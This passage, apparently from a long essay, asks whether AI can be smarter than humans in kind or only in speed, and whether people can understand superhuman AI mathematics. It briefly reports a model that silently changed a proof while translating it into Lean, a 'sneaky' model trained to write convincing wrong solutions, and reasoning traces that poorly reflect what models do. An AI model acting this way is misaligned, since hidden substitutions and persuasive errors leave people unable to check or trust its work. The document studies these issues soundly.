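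Whoever wrote the catalogue would strongly influence the result. Suppose it has 100 entries and the system would win on all but five. Splitting each of those five into ten more specific tasks would lower the system's share of wins from 95% to 66%, although its abilities haven't changed. There is no natural way to count tasks, because "writing" could be one entry or fifty. A panel could reduce the problem by weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them, but tasks that take few hours, such as negotiating a peace treaty, can matter a great deal.

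Tests also go out of date quickly. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks's scale, with only two years between their dates in the table. According to Genewein and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report found that performance had accelerated and that systems had saturated many benchmarks, meaning they scored close to the maximum. A saturated benchmark can't distinguish a system that is slightly better than people from one that is vastly better, and "greatly exceeds" requires that distinction. Errors in the official answers make this worse, because if 5% of them are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%.

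SuperARC handles saturation well because new and harder sequences take little effort to generate. Doing the same for tasks in diplomacy or child care is much more difficult.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Some people object that "smarter" assumes a single scale of intelligence, which they say doesn't exist. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*. It sits at the top of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, above the broad abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test. But a pattern found in people needn't hold for machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" with little reference to research on human intelligence tests. GPT-5's scores of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories suggest that a single number describes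 machine intelligence much less well than human intelligence.

If an AI outperforms humans on every measure, we can call it superior without combining the measures into a single scale. Similarly, if one athlete runs faster, jumps higher and lifts more than another, she is the better athlete no matter how the events are weighted. Decision theorists call this *dominance*. Dominitz and Manski describe one action as dominating another if it does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI. It represents a system's capability as a list of scores, one for each family of tasks, and a system reaches a level only if it passes the threshold in every family.

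Complete dominance is too strict a requirement, because even a much better thinker will sometimes do worse. In an example from Legg and Hutter, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Players get the note if they say yes, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. But in the 13th round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Even AIXI, which has the highest possible average reward across environments, doesn't get the highest reward in every one.

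Averaging over many rounds or many similar tasks removes most of this luck, so an AI could still dominate people on every broad family of tasks. But the breadth definition requires only "nearly every" task, so somebody has to decide whether the exceptions matter. A system that beats people at everything except chess problems is very different from one that beats them at everything except judging whom to trust. Applying the definition therefore still requires weighing tasks against one another, though only for the exceptions.

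On some tasks no system can do much better than people, because the necessary information is missing. Dominitz and Manski's main example is polling. Recent US election polls often get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. Suppose that exactly 2% answer and 55% of those favour one candidate. Her support among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 1.1% to 99.1%, unless the pollster assumes something about the people who didn't answer. Interviewing more people at the same response rate doesn't narrow this range. A cleverer pollster might find better assumptions or a new source of data, but Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI is on course to outperform people at this. A fair test should allow for ties on such tasks, since they result from the missing information rather than a weakness in the system.

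A different objection is that intelligence needs a body. Chen attributes this view to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and replies that AI can have cameras, other sensors and mechanical limbs. The objection is harder to dismiss when it concerns which tasks a definition should count. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six abilities from the list they started with, most of them involving the senses or movement. A system could therefore meet their definition of AGI and be unable to tie a shoelace. Chojecki, by contrast, includes embodiment as one of his ten abilities.

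*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a measure of biological intelligence must also account for survival, because an animal has to keep itself alive while it learns. The paper proposes dividing the skill a system gains by the data, energy, development and time required, then adjusting the result for how well the system maintained the conditions for its own survival. Current AI systems would presumably do badly on this measure, because people supply their electricity and repair their computers.

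Someone who uses the breadth definition can accept all of this by limiting the claim to cognitive tasks. A system could be better than us at nearly all of those without being better at plumbing or at staying alive unaided. People easily forget this restriction in everyday use. In a 2024 description of AGI that Dominitz and Manski quote, The Economist wrote of outperforming humans at most tasks, "whether making coffee or making millions". A system that could make millions but not coffee would still satisfy most versions of the breadth definition.

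## Could a slower mind do everything a better mind does, given enough time?

The breadth definition is about a system's results, while the speed and comprehension definitions are about how it gets them. Those two differ in kind only if some thinking is impossible for a slower mind, however long it works. If people could do everything a more capable AI does by taking a million times as long, "thinking that humans cannot easily follow" would just be a very large speed advantage.

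"Everything it does" could mean producing the same results or understanding them. Several of the arguments work for results and fail for understanding.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that time and memory are the only limits on what humans can understand. He thinks humans are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained. His argument relies on Alan Turing's discovery that a *universal computer* can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. For example, a phone could run a supercomputer's weather forecast, but it might finish too late for the forecast to be useful.

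Deutsch holds that the brain is universal in this sense. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *David Deutsch*, that all hardware limits on our thinking therefore come down to speed and memory, and that people can add to both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argued, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a 2016 interview with the writer Sam Harris, he said that if an explanation took up a terabyte and a brain held only 100 gigabytes, people could extend their memories, as they have done since the invention of writing.

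Bostrom argues that useful talents may need special circuitry, which seems to be a problem for this view. Deutsch answers that any special region of the brain communicates with the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same job, so a person who lacked the region could still have the talent. He guesses that a chimpanzee's brain has room for a human intellect, although installing one would take intricate surgery on its neurons, which he considers immoral.

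Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults can't do tasks like totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could learn such things if they acquired the culture that goes with them. Patel pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that people's hardware differs. Deutsch replied that some unidentified trait might lead adults to treat both twins alike. That is possible, but Patel's explanation needs fewer assumptions. Still, the twin studies don't refute Deutsch, because they measure what people can do in an hour or two, not in a thousand years.

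### Running a better mind by hand

Suppose a clerk has a complete description of an AI and simulates it with pencil and paper. If the AI needs a trillion operations per word, each word takes her tens of thousands of years. With a long enough life and enough paper, she would write exactly the answer the AI would have given. The argument from universality therefore works for results, provided that somebody gives her the program.

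A clerk who slowly carries out an AI's program by hand doesn't gain the AI's understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. If that is right, any understanding in the clerk's case belongs to the AI she is running, not to her.

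People give a universal computer its programs, but a scientist with an unsolved problem has to come up with the explanation herself. She could try every possible program in order of length, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of exactly 1,000 bits, and she would still have to recognise the right one. Deutsch accepts that some computations would outlast the universe, but he treats this as a limit of time, not of what computers can do. That distinction is fair, but it means "enough time" can be longer than the universe will exist.

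A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal. People have finite brains that they can't wipe and reload, so a limit on how much they can hold could also limit which theories they can entertain. Deutsch answers a similar worry about computers in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker. An ordinary computer also has finite memory, he says, but it behaves exactly like a universal machine as long as it doesn't run out of memory.

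People disagree about whether human thinking runs into the limit. A notebook gives someone more storage but doesn't let her hold more items in mind at once. If a theory makes sense only to a mind that can consider fifty parts together, she might easily write it all down and still never understand it. Deutsch would recommend an implant. That might well work, but then she would be succeeding because she had a better mind, not just more time.

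### The dog mind at high speed

Vinge's fast dog is the best-known example on the other side. However long it ran, it would presumably go on having dog thoughts.

Deutsch can accept nearly all of this. He told Patel that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of briefly making matters worse to get free. If its brain ran a million times faster, it would just shake itself a million times as often. He thinks humans have a program that can create new explanations and the dog doesn't. He calls gaining such a program a "jump to universality", and in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* he expects machines to achieve real AI by a similar jump rather than by getting gradually better at imitating people.

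Vinge and Deutsch therefore agree that extra time does little for a mind below some threshold. They disagree about whether there is another threshold above us. The dog example can't settle that, but it does refute the general claim that any slow mind can catch up with any better one.

Harris found it suspicious that humans should have only just become capable of unlimited understanding. He asked Deutsch to imagine seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand Turing's work. Deutsch replied that this had been the case for almost all of human existence. He said people had the capacity for science, but their cultures kept them from using it. This is a good defence of his claim about capacity, but it counts against the idea that time is enough, because people with brains like ours had many thousands of years and didn't discover computation until they had the right knowledge and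 institutions.

Vinge also doubted that a human mind could make use of unlimited time. He thought that a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look more like a tape loop than a person after a few thousand years, and that it would have to grow to live indefinitely. His view is untested and may be too pessimistic about someone who keeps learning from the outside world, but it is a reason to be careful with thought experiments that give one researcher a million years.

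### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, argues that some truths may be permanently beyond us. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the property of being an electron. More time wouldn't help the monkey, because it can't form the concepts it would need to think about electrons.

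McGinn's clearest example is an imaginary mind that can only form ideas by copying things it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it could not understand most of our physics. But it could still notice the events that physics explains, and would presumably be puzzled by them forever. He thinks we are in the same position about how the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He admits that our long failure to solve the problem suggests he is right but hardly proves it.

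Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn conflates two kinds of understanding. A person may be unable to grasp a true theory intuitively and still be able to find it, state it and use it. Perhaps nobody can imagine a particle being in two places at once, as quantum mechanics allows, but physicists can still use the equations to describe particles accurately. Vlerick and Boudry argue that the bafflement McGinn cites as evidence doesn't show that anything is closed to us, but they don't claim to have ruled out that possibility.

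The reply seems right, and it narrows what closure could mean for a comparison with AI. A slower mind might use a better mind's theories for centuries without finding them intuitive. McGinn's argument does show that complete openness isn't guaranteed, but a confirmed example of closure is much harder to give, because describing a truth in enough detail to show that people can't represent it would require representing it.

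Deutsch's more general complaint is that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. We have at least the start of an explanation for the monkey's limits, but the claim that humans have similar limits so far rests mostly on an analogy with the monkey.

### Direct and indirect reach

A slower mind could also build a better mind and ask it for the answer. Bostrom separates what a system can do itself, its *direct reach*, from what it can eventually do by creating other systems, its *indirect reach*. *Superintelligence 5* summarises his view that speed, collective and quality superintelligences have different direct reach because each is especially good at different tasks. But their indirect reach is the same, because each could in time create the others.

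Suppose a very fast mind of human quality can't solve a problem that needs a different kind of thinking. Running at 10,000 times normal speed, it might do what feels to it like 10,000 years of AI research in one calendar year, then hand the problem to an AI it has built. It is clearly less capable than a quality superintelligence at that task at the start, but the difference may not matter a year later.

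A mind's indirect reach includes whatever it could do through the systems it builds. Bostrom notes that humans have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence if they can eventually build one. Indirect reach is therefore a poor measure of who is smarter, since it might rank us equal to systems far more capable than we are. Genewein and colleagues exclude it from their threshold for ASI for this reason.

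Indirect reach can take too long to be useful. A patient with ten years to live gains nothing from a cure that arrives in a century, and in a conflict the other side may not wait. Indirect reach also depends on the builder succeeding in making a more capable mind, which the fast dog could never do, however much time it had.

### How people and AI agents used extra time

In METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues compared what human experts and AI agents achieved in limited time on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code for a graphics chip run faster. Each problem came with a working but poor solution, which scored 0, and a strong reference solution, which scored 1. The human data came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

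The agents and human experts were compared using the same total time for each problem. An agent could use that time for one long attempt or many short ones, and only its best result counted. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents at eight hours, and about twice as high as the best agent at 32 hours.

The agents tested ideas more than ten times as fast as people did, so in this experiment the slower minds overtook the faster ones when both had more time. No expert worked for 32 hours, though. The 32-hour human result is the best of several separate eight-hour attempts. Experts also spent part of their first two hours getting to know the problem, which makes the agents' early lead look larger.

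The agents in these results came from the generation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, whose time horizons were far shorter than those of 2026 systems, so an eight-hour crossover is almost certainly out of date. But METR's more recent language-model contest had a similar pattern, with human labour becoming better value than AI as budgets grew. This suggests that agents still got less from very large budgets than people did, though a single contest measured in dollars instead of hours can't show where the crossover is for other work.

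Different minds, in other words, get different returns from extra time. There may be no single speed factor that makes one equivalent to another.

### More attempts and longer reasoning

The simplest way to give an AI model more time is to let it try again. If it has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

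If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of succeeding at least once and 300 give 95%, but if the chance is zero, more attempts don't help. Deutsch and McGinn disagree about whether humans' chance of understanding a given truth is tiny or zero.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts improve a model's results. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%, so repeated attempts let a weaker model beat stronger systems that had only one.

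The comparison depended on automatic tests that could identify a correct fix. On maths problems without such a checker, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer or using another model to pick the best one. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. Further attempts still produced correct answers to more of the problems, but a system gains little from them if it can't tell which answers are correct.

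Letting a model search or revise its answer has similar limits. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that a small model with extra computing could beat a model 14 times its size on problems where the small model already had some success, but the extra computing helped very little on the hardest problems. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, for example because irrelevant details distracted them.

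In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether training a model to reason gives it new abilities or just makes it find answers sooner. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after this training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original ones solved more problems when given enough attempts. On these tests, the apparent improvement in thinking was mostly an improvement in speed. But *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that after much longer training, a model could solve some problems that the original failed however many attempts it had.

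Both findings could be true. A modest amount of training may mostly bring out what a model can already do, while much more training may add new abilities. Either way, a weaker model catches up only on problems that it has some chance of solving and where there is a way to check whether it has succeeded.

### Closing an 800-point gap

Even where extra time can make up for lower-quality thinking, a lot of it may be needed. Consider again the club player rated 2000 and the champion rated 2800. Suppose that each doubling of the club player's thinking time adds 60 Elo points to her rating. Closing the gap takes 800 ÷ 60, or about 13.3 doublings, which multiplies her thinking time by roughly 10,000. If the champion spends three minutes on a move, the club player needs about three weeks, so a 40-move game would take her more than two years.

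This assumes that the thirteenth doubling is worth as much as the first. If returns aren't constant, the answer is very different.

| What each doubling of time is worth | Doublings needed | Time needed, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 8 | 256 times |
| 60 points | 13.3 | About 10,000 times |
| 60 points, then 5% less each time | 21.4 | About 3 million times |
| 60 points, then 10% less each time | – | She never catches up |

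In the last row, all the doublings of her time together add no more than 600 points (60 ÷ 0.1). Someone who measured only the first two or three doublings could hardly tell that row from the one with constant returns. The 60 points is only an illustration, and the true value probably varies with the player and the time she already has.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far computing during training can replace computing during play, using programs that play the board game Hex. Over the range he tested, a program given ten times as much computing during training needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to perform equally well. Nobody has measured a comparable trade-off for a person trying to understand quantum gravity.

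A high exchange rate is also less of a barrier for machines than for people. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, in under seven years 10,000 times as much computing would cost what the original amount costs now. The club player can't expect her thinking to become more efficient nearly that fast.

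### A test of whether time is enough

Researchers could test this on two AI systems, using 200 problems that the stronger system solves reliably and whose answers a program can check. The weaker system would get the same amount of computing as the stronger one, then ten times as much, and so on up to a million times. It could keep unlimited notes but couldn't retrain itself or build a better system, since the test concerns direct reach.

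If its share of solved problems kept rising until it had solved nearly all of them, the systems would differ in speed rather than in kind, at least on those problems. If the share stayed at 60% through the last three tenfold increases, that would be good evidence of a difference in kind, but not proof. A million independent failures on a problem show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of success per attempt is below about three in a million.

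The researchers could then give the weaker system a good explanation of a solution it had missed and test it on altered versions of the problem. If it solved those, it had lacked the idea but not the capacity to use it. A system that failed after every explanation would look more like McGinn's monkey.

Deutsch could dismiss a failure by today's AI, because he doesn't think that getting better at imitating people makes a machine a universal explainer. Only an experiment on people could count against his view, such as the comprehension test in which specialists study an AI's solution for 100 hours. Their success would refute the claim that they couldn't understand it, but if they failed, Deutsch could still argue that they needed better teachers and much more time.

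## Does superior performance have to be hard for humans to understand?

People may be unable to understand a system that outperforms them because its reasoning is too hard for them, or only because nobody has explained it well. If poor explanation is the problem, study and teaching should help. Go and chess players have spent years learning from programs that beat them. Mathematicians have had much less time, since AI systems only began to solve their most famous problems in 2026.

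### What Go players learned after move 37

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely made that kind of move. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play gave a person about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match four games to one.

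People failed to predict move 37, as Vingean uncertainty would suggest, but they could understand it afterwards. Professionals explained how the stone helped AlphaGo build influence towards the centre of the board, and some began to play similar moves themselves.

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate each player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the moves AI would have made instead, which required generating 58 billion alternative game patterns. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions.

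This is good evidence that professionals benefited from the programs, but weaker evidence that they understood them. A player who memorises a program's opening moves without knowing why they work would still score well, because another program grades the moves. The comparison is also across time periods, so other changes in professional Go could explain some of the improvement. Shin and colleagues say only that the programs may have prompted players to break away from traditional strategies.

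### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A better test would be to teach people a specific idea and see whether they can use it in new chess positions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, and its concepts are somewhere in those numbers, without names. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. If *z*⁺ is the list for a position on the preferred line and *z*⁻ the list for one on a rejected line, they looked for a set of weights *v* such that

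*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step. In other words, the weighted total should be higher when play goes the way AlphaZero wants. They preferred weights that used only a few of the numbers, and treated each such set as a candidate concept.

Most candidate concepts would be useless to a grandmaster, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. They kept concepts that fitted positions from AlphaZero's games better than positions from human games, since people might not already have these concepts. They also tested whether a learner could pick up each concept by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checking whether it then chose better moves in other examples.

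Four top grandmasters each solved a set of positions alone, then studied positions along with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so the players had to work them out from examples. All four did better on the final set than on the first. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lacked, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

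The sample was very small, with only four players. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve one time in 16. The study also had no untaught group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. For example, the players may have learned to look for a surprising move without learning why it was good.

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so their experiment couldn't find a concept that no human could learn, even if AlphaZero had many. A larger sample wouldn't fix this bias. The experiment is still evidence against the claim that superhuman chess is always beyond human understanding. But we still don't know how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could learn, and solving a few of its positions takes far less skill than playing as well as it does.

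### How people can check a proof without following it

In chess, people can accept that a move is good because the program that chose it keeps winning. Mathematicians want a proof, and until recently a referee could check a new proof only by following it. Software can now check a proof without a referee having to follow it.

The main one is Lean, a programming language in which someone writes a theorem and every step of its proof as code. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, like any software, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

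Someone who knows the subject still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the file expresses the intended theorem, because a proof checker would also accept a correct proof of the wrong one. This can take a few minutes for a simple theorem, even if the proof runs to a million lines.

A person can check that a formal proof is internally consistent without understanding it. After OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, Neal McBurnett reported in *After the heroes* (2026) that he had downloaded all the formal proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, adding "not that I understood any of them".

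Some philosophers would say he missed the most valuable part. *Epistemic Value of Proof* describes a body of work on the difference between formal proofs, which are purely strings of symbols, and the informal proofs that mathematicians normally write. On one view in that literature, an informal proof is more than a shorter version of the formal one because it also contains knowledge of its subject.

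### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can start out smooth and then "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it can, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and the version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, took another 17.

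Three days later, the Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its own review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributes mathematicians' confidence in the result to the Lean check.

OpenAI also published a paper that sets out the argument in ordinary mathematical language. A natural assumption is that Lean had checked the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that it hadn't. They illustrate the problem with a much simpler theorem, that

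*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, although *p*(0) is 1. When they asked for the same proof in Lean, the model quietly used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the written proof is still wrong.

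In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean and is proved there by a substantively different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code can't be used to verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

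The paper is the version written for people, but nobody has formally checked its argument. So a mathematician who gets stuck on page 95 can't tell from the Lean certificate whether she has missed something or found a mistake.

A proof without any outside force would be a further result. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming one, but didn't include the numerical data that others need to check a key step.

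### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so some success is claimed on roughly 9% of them. Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42%, or about 156. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

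OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain problems. It had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, which said its involvement didn't validate the results. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group called publication a first step in human understanding.

Experts can follow at least some AI mathematics, although Hindustan Times describes some AI papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds". When specialists spent several days on an earlier paper of nearly 250 pages from OpenAI, they found that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers by humans without proper credit, Scientific American reports. They couldn't have recognised those ideas without following much of the argument.

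### Yang–Mills, Riemann and the missing explanations

Later that autumn, the gap between checking a proof and understanding it became much wider. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics are mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists said it was satisfied on 10 November, after confirming that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI hadn't yet released that written proof, so other mathematicians couldn't try to understand it either.

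The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, didn't think this proof required a new kind of thinking. It builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and Witten believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, people were capable of producing this proof, but too few worked on it.

The Riemann Hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function, whose positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need nearly 24 years to read it. Even then, she might not understand why the proof works, like Beisbart's super-scientist, who checked every step of a simulation without seeing why it came out as it did.

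Volunteers checked the proof in about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. The communities certified the proof as correct and said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.

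Hardly anyone claims to understand the argument yet. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard is 98 or 99% confident in the proof, but says that mathematicians really wanted to know *why* the hypothesis was true. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), defended Alpöge in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. He wrote that "now the work on RH can begin" and argued that a proof no longer comes with its author's understanding of it, as it used to.

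Much of the difficulty probably comes from poor exposition. Alpöge says that his code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem was that a number other than one half is either greater or less than one half. Getting lost in such a document doesn't show that the proof is beyond human understanding. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already posted a draft guide to the methods by 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

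There is also some evidence that the ideas themselves are hard. Alpöge chose the overall approach, yet he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. But he also says he isn't an expert in the branch of mathematics those parts use, so he may only need time to learn it.

Human mathematicians have also produced arguments that no individual can easily take in. A commenter on Calegari's post claimed that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is spread over the work of many people. That may be an exaggeration, but a proof can clearly be too long for one person to master even if no superhuman thinking went into it.

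### Training models to write solutions people can check

If a model's solutions were hard to understand only because it explained them poorly, developers should be able to train it to explain them better. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school-level maths problems. They first found that rewarding a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging whether these solutions were right.

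They then trained three models together. One, a smaller model called the verifier, rated how convincing the others' solutions were. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly and a "sneaky" model for wrong ones that it rated highly, and they trained the verifier on solutions from both. Over several rounds, the helpful model became more accurate and people got better at judging its solutions, although the training had used no human judgements of clarity.

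The model was less accurate than it could have been if trained for correct answers alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". A developer might avoid some of this loss by having one model find a solution and another rewrite it for people, but the Navier–Stokes case shows that a model asked to rewrite a proof may produce a different one.

This experiment suggests that how well people can follow a model depends on what its developer rewards as well as on how capable it is. But people already understand school maths, so the experiment can't show that the same training would make a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis easy to follow. Developers also report that the written reasoning of some recent models has become a less reliable guide to what those models do.

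### Evidence for the five meanings of "cannot follow"

The evidence is much stronger for some of the five meanings of "cannot follow" than for others.

| What people cannot do | Where researchers or players have observed it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next step | Go and chess | Equally good players also surprise each other |
| Produce the result unaided | Mathematical problems open for decades | More human labour might have been enough |
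| Check the result | AI papers without a formal proof, so far | Experts may simply need longer |
| Understand it after an explanation | Nowhere yet | No good explanation of the hardest proofs exists |
| Do any of these in the time available | The AI mathematics of autumn 2026 | The time has been only weeks or months |

Being unable to check a model's answers is likely to be a bigger problem outside mathematics. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, so a doctor who can't understand why a model recommends a drug can't use a proof checker to confirm the recommendation. She can run a trial, but it may take years and measures average results rather than the effect on her patient.

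Support for the strictest meaning, failure to understand even after a good explanation, comes from arguments such as McGinn's and from the comparison with animals. The chess study is slight evidence against it. The mathematical results so far provide very little evidence either way, because nobody has yet written a good explanation of them that mathematicians could try to understand.

### Separating a lasting limit from a lack of time or teaching

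A single test after a fixed period of study can't tell slow learning from a permanent limit. Suppose a specialist's score on questions about altered versions of a proof depends on her hours of study, *t*, as follows:

score = *c* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)).

Here *c* is the ceiling that her score approaches, and *τ* (tau) is a time in hours, which is longer for slower learners. After 100 hours, a specialist with a ceiling of 100% and a *τ* of 196 hours scores 40%, as does one with a ceiling of 40% and a *τ* of 20 hours.

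| Hours of study | Ceiling 100%, *τ* = 196 hours | Ceiling 40%, *τ* = 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 300 | 78% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 40% |

Researchers would therefore have to test the same people several times, with new questions each time. They would also have to vary the teaching, because a bad explanation might keep scores from rising. They could randomly assign 60 number theorists to study the Riemann proof from the original code, from the best explanation an AI could write, or from one that human experts had spent a year preparing. Each number theorist would also study a long, unfamiliar proof written by humans, to show that the questions can detect understanding.

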